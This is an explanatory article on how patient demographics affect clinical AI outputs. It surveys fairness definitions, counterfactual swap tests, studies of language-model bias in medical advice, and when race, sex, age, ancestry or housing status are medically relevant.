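# Patient demographics and fair answers from clinical AI

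## Clinical AI systems and the patient details they read

A clinical AI system is software that uses a model trained on past examples to answer medical questions or to produce a diagnosis, a risk score, a triage level (how urgently a patient needs care) or a treatment recommendation. Older medical software instead followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Along with symptoms and test results, a clinical AI system usually receives demographic attributes, which are facts about the groups a patient belongs to, such as race, sex, age, income or housing status. One fairness standard for these systems holds that the output should depend only on medically relevant facts, so it is unfair for a demographic attribute to change the output without a medical justification.

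Clinicians already use these systems on a large scale. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in JAMA in October 2026, of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions with AI. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions. Physicians' overall use of AI leans more toward paperwork. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of the 1,692 respondents reported using AI professionally, mostly to write documentation and to summarize.

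### Two kinds of system

Suppose a 55-year-old comes to an emergency department after two hours of pressing chest pain. The examination is normal and the electrocardiogram shows nothing alarming. The first blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, comes back just inside the normal range. The physician can send the patient home, keep them for a second troponin test, or order a scan of the coronary arteries.

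A large language model receives this case as text. Developers train such a model to predict the next word across enormous collections of writing, then tune it to follow instructions. The physician can type out the case and ask what to do next, or paste in the whole note. The patient could also have described the pain to a chatbot at home. Nobody fixes in advance what the input will contain, so anything in it can affect the answer, including the patient's name or a remark about the patient's job.

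Diagnostic and risk models take a narrower input. Developers build them from past cases with known outcomes, such as X-rays paired with radiologists' findings or hospital records paired with what later happened to the patient. For the chest-pain case, a risk model might take in age, sex, blood pressure and troponin and return the probability of a heart attack in the next thirty days. In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the United States reported using predictive models in their electronic health records, most commonly to forecast how inpatients' health would change or what risks they faced. The developer chooses the inputs, and an outsider with access to the documentation can at least check whether race is one of them.

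### How demographic details get in

Patient records often state demographics directly. Clinical notes often open with them ("a 55-year-old Black man with chest pain"), and record systems have separate fields for age, sex and race. Other entries are proxies, meaning pieces of information that reveal or stand in for others. In the United States, an insurer's name can suggest income or age, because Medicaid covers people on low incomes and Medicare mainly covers people over 65. Pronouns are a proxy for sex, and a first name is a proxy for sex and often for ethnicity. Free text may mention a night shelter, which can suggest homelessness, or an interpreter, which can suggest the patient's language background. A chest X-ray can also suggest sex by showing breast tissue.

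A model's answer may depend on how a case indicates the patient's demographic group, as well as on the group itself. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that developers train language models to respond carefully to protected attributes such as race, so a stated label could trigger a guarded answer where a name would not. They add that in real notes the name is often what indicates the group. If that is right, a tester who only writes "Black" or "white" into the case could miss a disparity that appears in practice. Their own experiment on pain cases did not support this concern, since pain ratings across 17 models did not differ reliably by race or sex under either cue. But they also cite work on other tasks in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so it would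 be rash to assume that one cue can stand for all the others.

The way patients write can also reveal information about them. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 2025 experiment in which researchers altered thousands of patient notes without changing the clinical facts. They swapped or removed gender markers, added typos and extra spaces to imitate patients with limited English or limited computer skills, or made the wording more hesitant to imitate patients with health anxiety. Four language models, including GPT-4, then judged whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive a resource such as a lab test. The models suggested managing at home 7 to 9% more often with the altered notes.

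The same models made about 7% more errors for female patients, and the gap remained after the researchers removed every gender cue. The models may have inferred the patient's sex from what was left, such as the complaint or the wording. Or the women's cases may have been harder to judge for reasons unrelated to any inference about sex. The experiment as reported does not show which explanation is right. If the first is, a hospital could delete the sex field and every pronoun and still have a system whose advice varied with sex.

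### What a model can learn from human care

Clinical AI models can respond to demographic details because they learn from the records and writing of a medical system that has treated groups differently. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-department study in which 57% of Black patients with a broken limb received pain medication, against 74% of white patients, although the two groups reported similar pain. If a model were trained on those records to predict whether a patient gets a painkiller, using race or any proxy for it would improve the prediction. The model would score well on held-out records from the same set because it had learned the disparity, and a hospital that used its predictions as recommendations would repeat that disparity with new patients.

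The choice of what to predict can do the same damage even without a visibly biased decision. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes an algorithm for allocating extra care that systematically underestimated the health needs of Black patients. The algorithm predicted cost as a proxy for need. When a group receives less care for the same illness, less is spent on its members, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of cost will rank them as healthier than they are.

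People pass on beliefs as well as decisions through what they write, and some of those beliefs are false. Hoffman and colleagues looked for such beliefs among 222 white, American-born medical students and residents. Each trainee read two mock cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and the other with a white patient. The case file stated the patient's race and gave a name, such as Darnell or Taneisha for a Black patient and Connor or Hannah for a white one. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a medication. The researchers counted a recommendation as accurate if it was a narcotic, which most of a panel of ten experienced physicians had advised for each case. Afterwards the trainees judged fifteen statements about biological differences between Black and white people, eleven of which were false.

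About half of the trainees marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. About 40% of the first-year students and a quarter of the residents thought that Black people's skin might be thicker. Trainees who were one standard deviation above the mean in false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were accurate about 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient. Trainees with fewer false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their recommendations were equally accurate for both patients. Averaged over all trainees, the patient's race made no significant difference to the pain ratings.

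The study measured trainees' beliefs rather than assigning them, so something else about these trainees may explain the link. The treatment result is also less secure than the pain result, because it fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers reanalyzed it with logit and probit models, which suit a yes-or-no outcome. In the pain ratings, trainees with more false beliefs unexpectedly differed from the others mainly by rating the white patient's pain higher.

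A companion experiment on 92 white laypeople recruited online found a similar pattern, but it later failed to replicate, according to *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. The retest was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which repeated 26 online experiments with samples that averaged 3.5 times the original size and replicated 14 of them. The project covered only online experiments, so it did not retest the trainee study, but the failed replication is a reason to be less confident in the general claim about beliefs and pain ratings.

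Researchers can test directly whether language models have absorbed such beliefs. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) gave the same cases and questionnaire to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, with prompts that supplied the age, sex and year of training of the human participants. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements and GPT-4 9%, compared with 12% for the trainees. Neither model rated Black patients' pain lower overall. When Deb and Rodman pooled the models with the humans, Black patients were less likely to get a high rating where false beliefs were present, but the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.01 to 0.64. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can absorb medical falsehoods about race from its training material at roughly the same rate as the people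 who produce such material, or at a higher rate.

A model trained on text that contains false beliefs about patients won't necessarily act on them. Its training text also includes the literature that debunks these beliefs, and developers adjust their models after the initial training. Young and Matthews reasonably take an early finding of unequal pain treatment in GPT-2 and GPT-3 to show that models can learn the disparity from text. They leave open whether any current system exhibits it, which has to be tested separately for each system.

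### Two patients with the same chest pain

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one patient case that differ only in a demographic attribute. For example, two emergency department records might describe the same chest pain, examination and test results in the same words, except that one describes the patient as Black and the other as white. A swap test gives a system both versions and compares the outputs. This test suits software better than people, because a model can read the second version with no memory of the first, whereas a trainee who saw the same case under two names would soon guess the purpose of the exercise.

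The system may advise a second troponin test for both patients, or it may advise keeping one for the test and sending the other home. Differences like this sometimes appear in swap tests of language models. How to interpret them depends on whether the attribute is medically relevant, meaning that it should change the best diagnosis or treatment decision given everything else known about the patient.

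If two patients' records differ only in age, a system that orders a coronary scan for the 75-year-old but not the 25-year-old has a good reason, since coronary disease is far more common at 75. This is a justified effect, a change in output that a demographic attribute causes for a sound medical reason. An unjustified effect is a change that the attribute causes without such a reason. For example, the records of two 55-year-olds might differ only in income, and the system might offer the richer patient the scan and the poorer one reassurance. Invariance means that the output stays the same when a medically irrelevant attribute changes, so an invariant system can still give the 75-year-old and the 25-year-old different advice.

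The pair that differs in race is harder to classify, and much of the argument about the standard starts there. People disagree about which demographic effects on a clinical AI system's output are medically justified, and whether the rest are unfair. Supporters of the standard say that a system may treat the two chest-pain patients differently only if someone can explain what about the heart or the treatment justifies it. Opponents answer that demographic attributes carry real information about disease, and that a system barred from using it will misjudge some patients, quite possibly in the groups that already fare worst. The two sides disagree most sharply about race adjustment, a term in a clinical formula that gives different results for patients of different recorded race. The word "unfair" is also open to dispute. Someone could agree that the poorer patient should have had the scan,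 yet consider the system's answer an ordinary medical error, to be counted and corrected like any other, and not an injustice as well.

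## The principle that like patients should get like answers

The fairness standard for clinical AI descends from Aristotle's rule to treat like cases alike. He argued that if several flute players are equally skilled, the one from the best family has no greater claim to the best flute, because good birth does not make anyone play better.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains, the rule gives no guidance until we know which features make two cases alike, and an aristocrat could accept it and insist that birth is the relevant feature. The law professor Westen went further in 1982, arguing that outside values have to settle who is alike, that the rule adds nothing once we have those values, and that we should therefore give up the language of equality. That seems too strong, because the rule still requires anyone who treats two people differently to point to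 a relevant difference between them.

For clinical AI, medicine supplies the outside values. Two patients are alike if they are alike in the medically relevant facts. Let m stand for those facts and s for everything else in the record, including any demographic attribute that is irrelevant to the case. A system f meets the standard if, for all values of s and s′,

f(m, s) = f(m, s′)

Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so "equal" means that each possible answer has the same probability for both patients. Age belongs in m for chest pain, so the formula allows different answers for the 25-year-old and the 75-year-old. The formula does not specify which facts belong in m, so people who agree on it can still disagree about whether to include race.

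### Three formal definitions

Computer scientists define like treatment in several ways, and the same system can meet one definition and fail another. In the usual notation, A is the demographic attribute, X is the rest of the record, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the system's prediction of it.

Unawareness means the system never receives A, so Ŷ = f(X). If two chest-pain records differ only in race, deleting race makes them identical. Deleting age does the same to the records of the 25-year-old and the 75-year-old, and the older patient may miss a scan he needs. Unawareness is also too lenient, because proxies for A remain in X.

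Individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) lists the probability of each output the system could give person x, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. The distance d measures how different the two people are for the task. Suppose a system keeps the white chest-pain patient for a second troponin test 90% of the time and the Black patient 60% of the time, and otherwise sends them home. One common choice of D is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. If race is irrelevant to the case, d is 0, and the system fails because D exceeds d. For the 25-year-old and the 75-year-old, d might be 0.8, which allows very different advice.

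All the medical judgment goes into choosing d, the distance that measures how alike two patients are. Dwork and colleagues want this distance to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They admit that obtaining it is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. The nearest medical example they found was AALIM, a cardiology project that matched patients on heart sounds, electrocardiograms and other data so that a physician could see what colleagues had concluded about similar cases, but it did not yet provide the distance they needed.

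Their condition is stricter than the standard in one way, because it also covers patients who are only nearly alike. If a hospital always sends home patients whose troponin is just under the limit and always keeps those just over it, D is 1 for two patients on either side of the limit, even though their troponin levels are almost the same. Medicine uses many such cut-offs, and few people would call them discrimination.

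Counterfactual fairness compares a patient with the same patient in an imagined world. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that for every output y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means "had A been set to". Both sides concern one patient, whose record is x and whose group is a. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations for how race and unobserved background factors produce the rest of the record. The analyst first uses the record to infer this patient's background factors, such as how diseased the heart really is, then changes the patient's race in the model and updates everything that depends on it. Finally, the analyst runs the system on the resulting record.

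Comparing the two chest-pain patients cannot show whether a system is counterfactually fair, because patients with the same record may have heart disease of different severity. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors refer Black patients to cardiologists less readily than equally ill white patients. White patients there have made two cardiology visits for each point on a scale of disease severity, and Black patients with the same severity have made two fewer visits. If both records list four visits, the white patient's severity is 2 and the Black patient's is 3. If the risk of a heart attack is 2% for each point of severity, the white patient's risk is 4% and the Black patient's is 6%.

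One model adds a percentage point of risk for each visit and does not use race, so it gives both patients a risk of 4%. A second model does the same but adds two points if the patient is Black, which gives the correct risks of 4% and 6%. Had the Black patient been white with the same heart, he would have made six visits. The visits-only model would then have put his risk at 6% instead of 4%, so it is not counterfactually fair. The model that also uses race gives him 6% either way.

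| Test | Model using visits only | Model using visits and race |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Passes | Fails |
| Individual fairness, if patients with equal visits count as alike | Passes | Fails |
| Individual fairness, if equally ill patients count as alike | Fails | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Passes |
| Swapping the patient's stated race | Passes | Fails |

Kusner and colleagues prove the same result for a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the calculation cancels the error exactly.

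The standard leads to the same conclusion as counterfactual fairness in the hospital example. Race doesn't affect the heart there, but it does affect what four visits indicate, so it is medically relevant given the rest of the record. The dispute over race adjustment is partly about whether recorded race is a reliable guide to interpreting real patients' records.

Individual fairness and counterfactual fairness can treat age differently. An accurate risk score for the 75-year-old would have been lower had he been 25, so counterfactual fairness with respect to age rules that score out. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. By their definition, even a perfect prediction is unfair if a protected attribute causes the outcome. A hospital could avoid the problem by not listing age as protected, or by using their path-dependent version, in which someone decides which causal routes from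 the attribute to the outcome are unfair and allows the rest. Both solutions require a judgment about relevance that the definition does not supply, just as individual fairness relies on d.

### What a text swap tests

Causal models require strong assumptions, and Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments on every variable could not fully test them. A swap test needs no causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) defines one for software that detects toxic comments. The paper's baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Garg and colleagues took a list of 50 identity terms from earlier research and required that exchanging one term for another, which turns a text x into x′, change the model's score f(x) by no more than a small tolerance ε. They call this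 counterfactual token fairness and describe it as more limited than the causal notion because it changes words, not anyone's identity.

The same limit applies in medicine. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which audits clinical language models by swapping descriptors, states that a swap tests whether the output is invariant to the string, not a causal counterfactual. The swap keeps the rest of the record fixed, including anything the patient's race has already affected. In the invented hospital, the visits-only model passes the test although it underestimates the Black patient's risk, and the model that is right about both patients fails. A swap is still an experiment on the system, because it shows whether the word itself changes the output. Kusner and colleagues similarly interpret randomized names on job applications as an intervention on perceived race, which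 is only one aspect of race.

Much of the literature on language models now uses the causal term "counterfactual fairness" for a test that changes the text of a prompt, so a paper that calls a model counterfactually fair usually means that the model passed this kind of test. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), a survey, defines counterfactual fairness as the response staying the same when identity terms in the prompt are replaced. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, cite the causal definition and then test medical question answering with rewritten patient descriptions. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, call fairness a causal property but change only the patient's pronouns.

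Free text raises a further difficulty, because two answers can differ in wording and still give the same advice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore compare what the answers convey. They write H(Y) for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of a response Y. For two prompts x and x′ that differ only in their demographic wording, they require that

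p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

for every h. They have no general way to compute H, so in training they substitute scores from a reward model, a second model that rates the quality of responses.

Researchers can try to get closer to the causal definition by changing more of the record. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) worked with a model that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children. They made one set of pairs by flipping only the recorded race. For another set, they had a language model also change any feature it classified as affected by race. They discarded about a third of these rewritten records (127 of 398) because the records broke causal patterns that they had estimated from the data.

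They then adjusted the risk model's internal activations to weaken the influence of race. With plain flips, the average gap in predicted probability within a pair fell by 0.154, and accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. With the rewritten records, the gap fell by only 0.021 and accuracy did not change. Anderson and colleagues suspect that plain flips create unrealistic patients, so the correction removes more than race. But the two sets also differed in size and filtering, so the comparison doesn't establish this explanation.

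### Fairness between groups

The definitions so far compare one patient with another, or with an imagined version of the same patient. Group fairness compares rates across whole populations. Demographic parity requires that the system give a positive output equally often in each group, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). If one group has more heart disease, that would be a strange thing to want from a heart-attack score. Equality of opportunity looks only at people who have the condition:

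P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In the emergency department, this means the system detects the same share of heart attacks in each group. A stricter measure, equalized odds, also requires equal rates of false alarms.

A system can pass an individual test and fail a group test. Suppose a system keeps everyone with pressing pain and sends the rest home. Adding or deleting a line about an interpreter never changes its answer, so it passes the individual test. Now suppose that 100 English speakers and 100 patients who need an interpreter arrive with heart attacks. The notes describe the pain as pressing for 80 of the English speakers and burning for the rest. Only 60 of the patients with interpreters have notes that say "pressing", because translation loses some of the detail. The system therefore catches 80% of heart attacks in the first group and 60% in the second.

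The hospital could close the gap by also keeping half of the interpreter patients whose notes contain "burning". The system would then catch 60 + 20 = 80 heart attacks in that group, and equality of opportunity would hold. But the system would fail the swap test, because an English speaker with burning pain would always go home, while a patient with the same note and an interpreter would have a 50% chance of staying. Garg and colleagues point out more generally that a classifier can satisfy one kind of fairness while completely failing the other.

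This does not necessarily mean that the principles conflict. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, attributes the apparent conflict to blunt use of the measures and recommends looking for the source of the unfairness in each setting. Here, the source is that descriptions of pain are less reliable after translation. If the system kept patients with either kind of pain, it would catch every heart attack in both groups and pass the swap test. However, more healthy people would wait in the emergency department, and a hospital with few beds might not have room for them.

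### When the same answer is not good enough

A system that sends every chest-pain patient home is perfectly invariant and also satisfies unawareness, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. Dwork and colleagues note that treating everyone identically always meets their condition for individual fairness, so they pair it with a measure of how useful the outputs are. Kusner and colleagues likewise say that their definition of counterfactual fairness does not measure how good a predictor is.

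Invariance can also hide a failure that affects one group. A system might tell anyone who asks about an inflamed rash to look for red patches. That description works well for light skin, but on dark skin the same inflammation may look purple, brown or gray, so a patient who looks for red may find none and decide not to see a doctor. A swap test would not detect the problem, because every patient gets the same words. Garg and colleagues describe the formal equivalent, a model whose outputs are identical for all counterfactual pairs but correct only in the contexts where one of the groups appears.

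Skin color is medically relevant here because it changes what the patient should look for. The standard therefore permits different answers, but it doesn't require them. Giving every patient the same answer also meets the standard, since that answer can't depend on an irrelevant fact. Aristotle did require different treatment for people who differ in relevant respects, in proportion to the difference, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as proportional equality. Some AI researchers now test models for difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently where the facts require it.

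Many swap tests cannot detect this kind of failure because they leave out the questions on which a system ought to adapt. Xiao and colleagues, for example, started with 1,273 medical exam questions and kept 801, after removing, among others, those in which race or sex might affect the correct diagnosis. That is sensible if the aim is to find unjustified changes. Demir and colleagues instead labeled each of their roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic difference matters to a correct answer, and tested the two kinds separately.

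Better advice about the rash could still be the same for every patient. The system could tell everyone how the rash looks on both light and dark skin, and it would get the same perfect score on a swap test as a system that mentions only red patches.

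## When a demographic fact is medically relevant

The condition f(m, s) = f(m, s′) can be applied only after someone decides which facts belong in m. Whether an attribute is medically relevant depends on the decision the doctor is making and what else the doctor knows about the patient. A fact can be very informative before a blood test and add nothing once the result is known, so attributes can't be sorted once and for all, with age always counted as medical and income as social.

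Suppose a patient's record is x and a doctor is choosing between several actions. A demographic attribute A is irrelevant to the choice if, given x, it changes neither the probabilities nor the best action. The first part means that for every outcome y, every action t and any two values a and a′ of the attribute,

P(Y = y | X = x, A = a, T = t) = P(Y = y | X = x, A = a′, T = t)

The second part is needed because an attribute can change how much an outcome matters as well as how likely it is. Preventing a heart attack usually gains more years of life for a 50-year-old than for an 85-year-old, so the best treatment might differ for two patients with the same risk.

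An attribute can also change a patient's risk without changing the best action. Whether it is relevant then depends on what the system outputs. A system that reports the risk should report a different number, while one that only recommends for or against a scan should give the same recommendation.

### A gene variant and two groups

Take an invented disease and a gene variant that occurs in 10% of group A and 2% of group B. In both groups, the risk of disease is 50% for people with the variant and 1% for people without it. Before anyone has a gene test, the risks are

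Group A: 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 1% = 5.9%

Group B: 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.98%

If doctors order further tests whenever the risk exceeds 4%, they will order them for everyone in group A and no one in group B. A clinical AI system that followed the same rule would change its answer when a tester swapped the patient's group, and that change would be justified.

Once the gene test result is in the record, a carrier's risk is 50% and a non-carrier's is 1%, whichever group they belong to, so a system has no medical reason to treat carriers from the two groups differently. The gene result is also a much better guide to who needs further tests. With 1,000 people in each group, giving further tests to everyone in the higher-risk group would find 59 of the 79 cases by testing 1,000 people. Giving them only to carriers would find 60 by testing 120.

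A real statistical difference does not always change a decision. In the same example, group A has three times the risk of group B, but doctors would test everyone if the threshold were 1.5% and no one if it were 8%. Group membership affects the decision only when the threshold lies between 1.98% and 5.9%.

Group membership becomes useless here only because the gene test is perfect and the variant accounts for the whole difference between the groups. If the test missed a fifth of carriers, patients who tested negative would still have a risk of 2.1% in group A and 1.2% in group B. Group membership would then still be informative, but the decision would be the same because both risks are under 4%.

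Medical records often capture imperfectly the facts that would be more informative than race. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research by Zink and colleagues on family history, which medical records capture less well for some racial groups than for others. Race can then remain informative because of these gaps, which does not imply that the groups differ biologically.

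### Anatomy, age and a drug reaction

A patient whose record gives their sex as female very likely has a cervix, so it is reasonable for a system that sends cervical screening reminders to use the sex field when it has no other information. If the record also lists an operation that removed the womb and cervix, the sex field adds nothing. A transgender man who still has a cervix needs the reminder even if his record lists him as male. Recorded sex is a proxy for anatomy here, just as a demographic category can be a proxy for the gene variant.

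Sex is harder to replace in some other decisions. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) describes a heart-risk formula that American guidelines have used to decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The formula's inputs include sex, age, race, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol. A list of the patient's organs would not replace sex in that formula, because it would not capture whatever makes men's and women's heart risks differ.

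Age belongs in the formula for a similar reason. It is a proxy for decades of arterial wear that blood pressure and cholesterol readings do not fully measure. A scan can show some of that wear directly, and a 75-year-old whose scan shows clear arteries is at lower risk than his age alone would suggest. Age then matters less, but no routine test makes it irrelevant.

Ancestry is a harder case. The drug carbamazepine is a good example because the official advice on it is changing. Doctors prescribe it for epilepsy, bipolar disorder and a form of facial pain. In rare cases it causes a reaction in which the skin detaches, called Stevens-Johnson syndrome or, when more extensive, toxic epidermal necrolysis. Up to 5% of patients with Stevens-Johnson syndrome die, as do over 30% of those with toxic epidermal necrolysis. *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine* (Galloway,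 Dello Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites reaction rates of 1 in 400 among Han Chinese patients who take the drug and 1 in 20,000 among Europeans.

An inherited variant of an immune gene, HLA-B\*15:02, explains much of this difference. In Southeast Asian populations, carriers' odds of the reaction are about 48 times those of non-carriers. Galloway and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers tested 4,855 Han Chinese patients before treatment and kept the 372 carriers off carbamazepine. None of the patients who then took the drug had the reaction, although past rates predicted about ten cases.

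In December 2007 the FDA, the American drug regulator, announced a warning based on the variant. Novartis' *Tegretol*, the prescribing information for a brand of carbamazepine, tells doctors to test patients with ancestry in populations where the variant may be present. Golden State Medical Supply's *Carbamazepine Tablets 200 mg* (2025), the label of a generic version, gives the same instruction. British regulators gave similar advice in 2008, naming patients of Han Chinese, Hong Kong Chinese and Thai origin. But in April 2026 Galloway and colleagues published a British guideline that recommends testing every new patient regardless of ancestry. UKCPA's *Carbamazepine*, an entry in a pharmacists' handbook, now includes both recommendations.

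Ancestry is a crude guide to who carries the variant. *Investigation of the Prevalence of the HLA‐B\*15:02 Allele in the Asian Populations* (Biswas, Murad and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on almost 300,000 people. The variant made up under 1% of copies of the gene in Japan and 22% in the Philippines, although the Philippine sample had only 50 people. Within China, the figure ranged from zero in a Tibetan sample to 35.8% among the Bulang people of Yunnan. A record that lists a patient only as "Asian" does not capture these differences. Novartis calls population rates a "rough guide" and warns that ancestry is hard to establish and often mixed. Some patients do not know their ancestry or prefer not to give it. A Canadian group strongly recommends the test when a patient's origin is unknown, according to *Pharmacogenetics Guidelines*, a comparison of national recommendations.

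Suppose evaluators use a swap test to ask a clinical AI system what to do before starting two patients on carbamazepine, one Han Chinese and one white. Under the American label, the system should order the gene test for the Han Chinese patient but need not order it for the white patient. Under the new British guideline, it should order the test for both. Ordering the test only for the Han Chinese patient is therefore justified under the American label but not under the British guideline.

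Once the gene result is back, ancestry should make no difference in either country. That conclusion rests partly on Galloway and colleagues' assumption that European carriers face the same risk as Southeast Asian carriers. European carriers are so rare that nobody has measured their risk well, but the assumption is reasonable given how the variant is thought to act on the immune system. Severe skin reactions are very unlikely after three months on the drug, so neither ancestry nor the variant matters much for a patient who has already taken it for a year.

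### Social facts and the task at hand

A hospital is about to discharge a patient with an infected leg wound. The standard plan is to rest with the leg raised, change the dressing every day and return in a week. If the patient sleeps outdoors, that plan will probably fail, so a system that recommends a longer stay or a bed in a recovery unit has a medical reason for treating this patient differently.

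The same patient also has a CT scan for suspected appendicitis. An inflamed appendix looks the same whether or not the patient has a home, so a system that reads the scan differently because the notes mention a shelter has made a mistake. Whether a demographic fact is relevant therefore depends on the task as well as the fact. Income, for example, may affect which of two equally good drugs a patient can afford to keep taking, but not whether the patient needs one.

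A demographic fact can be relevant to one task and irrelevant to a similar one. Tuberculosis is more common among people who live in shelters, so an unexplained shadow on a shelter resident's chest X-ray is somewhat more likely to be tuberculosis. Housing status is therefore relevant when a doctor ranks the possible causes, until a sputum test settles the diagnosis, but not when she describes what the X-ray shows. A hospital that wanted to list the relevant attributes would need a separate list for each task, and many of the entries would change as test results came in.

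### Asking instead of inferring

Even when a social fact matters, a demographic label may be a poor substitute for it. A discharge plan, for example, depends on whether the patient has somewhere clean and dry to rest this week. A note saying that the patient lives in a shelter may be a year old, and the patient may have since moved in with a sister. A system that converses with patients or doctors can ask where the patient is staying now.

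Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, show what can go wrong when language models infer such things. They had five models answer a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 invented women. The women's ages, races, religions and education matched the overall mix among 627 American patients who had answered the same questions for an earlier study.

Among the real patients, Black women reported less worry than white women about being judged, but four of the five models portrayed the invented Black women as significantly more worried. Of the real patients, 36% said they had never withheld information about their abortion from someone close to them, an answer the models never gave. The earlier study recruited its patients in 2011, so its results don't show how women feel now, but race gave the models no sound basis for guessing an individual's feelings.

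Sharma and colleagues then asked five specialists in reproductive and maternal health to interpret the results. The specialists used some facts about patients as cues, mainly to decide what to ask next. One said that repeated abortions can be a sign of partner violence, and that she would respond by asking what the relationship was like. They were warier of using race as a cue. A clinician pointed out that "Black" covers immigrants from the Caribbean and from Africa, whose religious lives may differ widely. Another specialist worried that a system that pressed a patient about a presumed fear of judgment could persuade her that she ought to be afraid.

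These five people were reading questionnaires, not conversations, and their views concern feelings more than physical disease. Patients can usually describe their feelings but may not know whether they carry a gene variant, and an unconscious patient can't answer either kind of question. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that asking also burdens people, because each question requires another decision about what to disclose, often on a painful subject. They recommend asking only for what the immediate advice requires.

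### What information is worth

Decision theory has a way to compare the benefit of a question or test with its downsides. Information is worth using only if it can improve a decision. Its value is the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it.

In the gene example, suppose one further test costs 1 unit. A threshold of 4% implies that finding a case is worth 25 units, because 25 × 0.04 = 1. Testing a person whose risk is p then has an expected gain of 25p − 1. If the groups are the same size, the average risk is 3.94%, just below the threshold. A doctor who knows nothing about the patient would therefore not test, and the gain would be zero. The table gives the average gain per person when the doctor knows more.

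| What the doctor knows | Who gets further tests | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No one | 0 |
| Group | Everyone in group A | 0.24 |
| Gene variant | Carriers | 0.69 |
| Group and gene variant | Carriers | 0.69 |

Knowing the group is worth 0.24 units on its own and nothing once the variant is known, but finding the variant requires a gene test, which also costs money. In group A, the test raises the average gain from 0.475 to 1.15, so it is worth up to 0.675 units. In group B, it raises the gain from zero to 0.23. If the test costs 0.4 units, doctors should order it only for group A, and if it costs 0.1, they should order it for everyone. Group membership can therefore be relevant to ordering the test and irrelevant to every decision after it.

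The American and British advice on carbamazepine can be understood in the same way. Galloway and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors must test 461 Asian patients for HLA-B\*15:02 to prevent one severe skin reaction. For a second variant, HLA-A\*31:01, which also occurs in Europeans, the estimate is 3,667 northern Europeans tested per severe reaction prevented. Ancestry greatly affects how many reactions testing prevents, but a health service that can test cheaply may reasonably ignore ancestry when deciding whom to test.

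*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to data on about 18,000 American adults. A model that used only age and body mass index put some Asian patients' risk of diabetes at 1% when about 2% of them had it. Adding family history, waist size, income and several other facts did not remove the errors, so race and ethnicity remained informative, unlike group membership after the gene test.

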